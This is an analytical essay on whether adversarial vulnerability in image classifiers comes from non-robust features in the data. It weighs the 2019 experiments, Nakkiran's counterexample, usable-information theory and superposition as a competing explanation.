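The 2019 experiments are good evidence that photographs contain brittle patterns that predict their labels. Whether a learner finds those patterns depends on the learner, and relying on them is only one of several reasons a network can be vulnerable to adversarial examples. Much of the dispute about whether non-robust features are "in the data" comes from treating these three claims as one.

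The *existence claim* is that the data distribution contains patterns that predict the label but that a small change to the input can reverse. The *accessibility claim* is that any good learner will find these patterns. The *causal claim* is that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they rely on these patterns. The table shows which claim each earlier result is relevant to.

| Result | Claim | What follows |
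|---|---|---|
| Students trained on shifted targets classify ordinary photographs far better than the 5.8% baseline | Existence | Real photographs contain brittle patterns that predict the label |
| Five convolutional architectures learn from one ResNet-50's perturbations | Accessibility | Several designs can learn the patterns when nothing else in the training set helps |
| Ordinary networks share only some of their non-robust features | Accessibility | Networks that see whole photographs can settle on different patterns |
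| Self-supervised learners gain little from a supervised network's features | Accessibility | Some good learners may miss most of these patterns |
| Students can't learn from Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations | Causal | Some attacks succeed without using any such pattern |

A model trained without labels failing to learn non-robust features can't refute the claim that they exist in the data. The claim requires only that some function of the image predicts the label and that a small change to the image can reverse the prediction. One such function, tested on new images, is enough to establish the claim, even if many other models fail to learn the pattern.

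### Why a perfect learner could still be vulnerable

Ilyas and colleagues stated the causal claim strongly, calling vulnerability "a direct result of our models' sensitivity to well-generalizing features in the data". They also came close to the accessibility claim, arguing that classifiers trained on separate samples are likely to use similar non-robust features because these are inherent to the distribution.

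Ilyas and colleagues' best argument is theoretical. They considered two classes of pictures that follow normal distributions with averages $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$, which records how much the pictures vary in each direction. The most accurate classifier predicts the sign of $x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives extra weight to directions in which the pictures vary little, because even a small difference there is informative. But an attacker's $L_2$ limit treats all directions alike, so the attacker can make a change that is short in $L_2$ length but large compared with how much the data vary in that direction. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for a fixed total variance, an attacker does the least damage when the data vary equally in every direction.

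The earlier two-feature example, in which the visible feature is large but noisy and the hidden one is faint but more reliable, has this form. The best possible classifier gets 73% of clean pictures right, but a perturbation of length 0.5 reduces that to less than 0.1%. A classifier that ignores the hidden feature gets 63% of clean pictures right and 57% under the same attack. The best classifier is vulnerable because it uses everything that predicts the label. It has not overfitted, and more data would not improve it.

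Ilyas and colleagues described adversarial examples as "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon". They argued that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern. People call some patterns non-robust because they have their own idea of which changes to an input are small.

In the theory, vulnerability can depend on the training method as well as the data. Ilyas and colleagues also described a similar distribution on which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Standard training still finds an accurate but fragile classifier there, and only adversarial training finds the robust one.

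In their 2019 reply to critics, Engstrom and colleagues, who include all the original authors, wrote that they had not meant to claim that adversarial examples can never be bugs, since earlier work had proved that overfitting and high dimensionality can also cause them. They also had not meant that the dataset is the only cause, so they allowed that only certain architectures might learn some of the non-robust features.

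These disclaimers remove the general accessibility claim and weaken the causal one. The remaining claim is that fixing bugs will not be enough to make networks robust, because networks will keep using brittle but useful patterns. This is much easier to defend than the sentence about "a direct result", and the shifted-target experiment supports it well.

### Must a real feature help every kind of learner?

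Li and colleagues hold that a truly useful feature, like the ones people use, should work under many learning paradigms. This is a reasonable guard against artefacts, because a pattern that helps supervised, contrastive, masked and diffusion learners is unlikely to be a by-product of one loss function.

But disagreement between instruments is only weak evidence that something isn't real, even though agreement is good evidence that it is. A real radio source, for example, can be invisible to every optical telescope. A more direct way to check whether non-robust features are artefacts is to test whether they predict the labels of unaltered photographs, and supervised students pass this test.

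The criterion also wrongly assumes that a pattern that helps predict labels should help reconstruct pictures. A faint pattern does little to lower reconstruction error, but it can still predict labels well if it separates the classes widely compared with how much it varies within each one.

In the two-feature example, the hidden feature accounts for about 0.12% of the total variance, but on its own it classifies 69% of pictures correctly, compared with 63% for the visible feature. If a model could store only one of the two numbers, the hidden one would be better for predicting the label and the visible one for reconstructing the picture.

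The same is true of features that people use. The hallmark on a spoon shows whether the spoon is silver but takes up very little of a photograph, while the tablecloth may fill half of it and reveal nothing about the metal. A masked autoencoder will probably learn the tablecloth first, because the tablecloth makes up more of the pixels it is trained to reconstruct.

Li and colleagues' criterion is still a sensible way to pick out general-purpose features. Researchers train encoders without labels so that they can reuse them for many tasks, and a pattern that helps with only one objective is of little use for that. But the criterion is too strict as a test of whether a pattern exists in the data, and would be even if the experiment had none of the design problems described earlier.

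### Does the 2019 definition exclude anything?

The 2019 definition counts any function of the image as a feature, so Nakkiran's objection that the definition is vacuous is relevant to the claim that non-robust features exist.

The 2019 definition of a useful, non-robust feature includes functions that nobody would call patterns in photographs, as an artificial example shows. CIFAR-10 stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. If $f$ is a robust feature, such as furriness, we can define $f'(x)$ to equal $f(x)$ when every value in the picture is a whole number, and $-f(x)$ otherwise. The two functions agree on every photograph in the collection, so $f'$ is as useful as $f$. But raising a single value by a thousandth of a brightness step flips the sign of $f'$, so $f'$ is non-robust.

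Nakkiran wanted an intrinsic definition of non-robust features that depends only on the geometry of the data, not on the family of classifiers or the training sample. He knew of no satisfactory definition but constructed a dataset that should have no non-robust features under any reasonable one. Each image is all black or all white, with slight noise around pixel values of −1 or 1, and 10% of the images are mislabeled. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel.

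Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 per pixel could then reverse its answer on almost every test picture. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the vulnerability came from fitting the noise. This rules out the causal claim as a complete explanation. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the example and pointed out that the vulnerability disappears without label noise or overfitting.

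Ilyas and colleagues argued earlier that their students could not have succeeded by learning such artificial features, and this argument also applies to $f'$. But it relies on a particular kind of network to determine what counts as a feature, and Nakkiran wanted to avoid that dependence on classifiers.

### Information that only some predictors can use

Perhaps that dependence is unavoidable. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory in which the amount of information in something depends on who is trying to use it. Its main example is an encrypted message, which is almost useless to anyone without unlimited computing power. In Claude Shannon's information theory, the message still carries as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, because someone with that power could decrypt it.

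Their definition starts with a *predictive family* $\mathcal{V}$, the set of models that an observer may use. Each model $f$ receives an input $x$, or no input at all (written $\varnothing$), and returns a probability for every possible value of the target $Y$. The family must also let the observer ignore the input. The uncertainty left after seeing the input is the lowest average loss that any model in the family can reach:

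$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big].$$

Usable information is the amount by which the input reduces the uncertainty:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this is Shannon's mutual information. A smaller family leaves at least as much uncertainty as a larger one that contains it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls the measure "observer-relative". *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) adds that the amount of information a learner can use depends on how complex its functions can be and on its inductive biases, the kinds of pattern it tends to prefer.

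To apply this to non-robust features, imagine a collection of photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. A visible pattern indicates the right animal in 70% of them and a faint pattern in 90%, and within each class the two patterns err independently. A small perturbation can always reverse the faint pattern but never the visible one. An observer who hasn't seen a photograph lacks one bit of information about its label. The table shows how much of that bit different observers can recover.

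| Models the observer may use | Usable information |
|---|---|
| Any function of both patterns | 0.57 bits |
| Any function of the faint pattern alone | 0.53 bits |
| Functions whose answer no small perturbation can change | 0.12 bits |
| A linear probe on an encoder that has discarded the faint pattern | 0.12 bits |

The photographs are the same in every row. A predictor whose answers must hold under small perturbations can't use the faint pattern, and people are roughly in this position. The linear probe can't use the pattern either, because the encoder has discarded it. Neither result shows that the photographs lack the other 0.45 bits.

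Li and colleagues' usefulness score is a similar measure, but it uses accuracy instead of bits, and its family consists of linear probes on a frozen encoder. The minimum score across paradigms is the score of the observer least able to use the feature.

A feature can depend on the observer and still be a property of the data, just as sugar's solubility depends on the solvent but is still a property of sugar. Once someone specifies the family of predictors and the permitted perturbations, the distribution determines how much information the non-robust features carry. Researchers can also estimate this amount from samples. Xu and colleagues proved that the error in estimating usable information typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, if the family isn't too complex.

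On this view, non-robust features are a property of the data distribution, but only relative to a kind of learner. The existence claim holds for supervised convolutional networks, the best-tested case. The accessibility claim makes sense only if we specify which learners it covers, and "any good learner" is too broad.

### Training on data without non-robust features

If non-robust features cause vulnerability, removing them from the training set should make networks robust. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training new networks in the ordinary way on the robust version of their feature-matched set. The networks had good accuracy under attack. Engstrom and colleagues cited this as evidence that ordinary architectures and training methods don't inevitably produce vulnerable networks.

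Li and colleagues repeated the test with AutoAttack, which is more reliable than PGD. Their network classified 81.79% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 12.37% when the attack could change each colour value by up to 4/255. They inferred that the data are not the only source of vulnerability.

The right comparison for the 12.37% is the 0.00% that a network trained on ordinary photographs scored under the same attack, not the 10% expected from guessing, because an attack can push accuracy below chance. So changing only the data did help a little. The source network had trained against $L_2$ attacks, and the new network did somewhat better under an $L_2$ attack of length 0.5, scoring 19.49%. But the type of attack can't be the main problem, since a network trained on pictures made with an $L_\infty$-robust source scored just 3.52% against the $L_\infty$ attack.

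Li and colleagues' conclusion is correct, as Nakkiran's black and white pictures independently show, but this experiment doesn't prove it. The altered pictures may still contain non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that they could not guarantee removing features that the source network doesn't use. The result still weakens the best evidence that changing the data is enough to produce a robust network.

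### Superposition as a rival explanation

In a more recent theory, the cause is how networks store what they learn. *Superposition* means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Here a feature is a direction in the layer's activations, not a function of the image as in the 2019 definition. A layer with 20 neurons can have at most 20 mutually perpendicular directions, so if it stores 100 features, some of their directions must overlap.

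Suppose feature $i$ has direction $v_i$, of length 1, and is active to degree $a_i$. The layer's activation is $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$, and reading off feature $j$ gives

$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The sum on the right is interference from other features. It is usually small because most features are inactive in any one picture, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly at once. Suppose the target direction has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 1,000 others, and the attacker can change the feature activations by up to 0.5 in $L_2$ norm. If all the directions were perpendicular, the attacker could raise the target's reading by at most 0.5. With the overlaps, the best attack raises it by $0.5\sqrt{1+1000\times0.1^2}\approx1.66$.

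Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argued that superposition, where a network represents more features than it has hidden units, may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. When features were active less often, the networks represented more of them and became more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced superposition. There is therefore evidence that superposition affects robustness and that training for robustness affects superposition, but only in toy models.

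Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in real networks, so they used sparse autoencoders to compare ResNet-18s with different amounts of adversarial training. These autoencoders try to break a layer's activations into a large set of rarely active features. They reconstructed the more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. PGD also raised the number of active features in the last stage from about 126 to 351. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) caution that other differences between the networks could affect reconstruction error.

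Measurements in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) suggest that adversarial training reduces superposition when a task is hard relative to the network's size, but can increase the number of features when the task is easy.

The most precise evidence comes from *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025). They built an artificial task in which a network must pick the class with the most evidence, and controlled how much the network had to compress that evidence. PGD found almost exactly the perturbations predicted by the overlaps between features, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

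Stevinson and colleagues disagree with Ilyas and colleagues about what makes a feature fragile. In their account, the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it separately and brittle in one where it overlaps with others, so fragility would depend on how the network represents the feature. This challenges Ilyas and colleagues' claim about the cause of fragility, but not their claim that useful non-robust features exist. Gorton and Lewis explain the success of the 2019 students by saying that perturbations contain combinations of "genuinely useful circuits", so they already accept that what the students learned is useful on real pictures.

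Stevinson and colleagues varied how often evidence for different classes occurred together. When it occurred independently, networks with different starting weights arranged their features differently, and attacks transferred between them only 5% of the time. Strong correlations led every network to nearly the same arrangement, and transfer rose to 98%. So even if superposition makes a network vulnerable, the data distribution can determine which perturbations work and whether they transfer to other networks.

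The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues placed a narrow layer before the final classifier of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. Overlaps between the ten classes predicted the side effects of attacks on other classes with a correlation of 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Shi and colleagues report that accuracy under attack stayed low and roughly flat as the layer narrowed. If overlap in that layer were the main cause of vulnerability, accuracy should have been higher when the layer was wider. Superposition in earlier layers could still be responsible, but nobody in this exchange measured it directly. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

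The two explanations may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) trained toy networks on 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, meant to represent robust and non-robust features. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level tested. On this account, adversarial training reduces superposition because it leaves the network with fewer features to store.

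However, the toy setting made that outcome likely. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the attack's limit was 10% of the average input's length. By a rough calculation, that limit is about five times the largest value a weak feature could take, so the attack could overwhelm any of them. The networks also reconstructed their inputs instead of predicting labels, so "non-robust" here meant only "weak".

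Repeating the relabelling experiment on Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task would test the two explanations more directly. When the pieces of evidence in the data are independent, each network arranges its overlaps differently. An attack adds both interference and real evidence for the target class, so if a new network could still learn the task from another network's perturbations, it would probably be learning from the real evidence. If it could learn only when correlations in the data forced both networks into the same arrangement, the student networks in the 2019 experiment may have depended on shared overlaps too.
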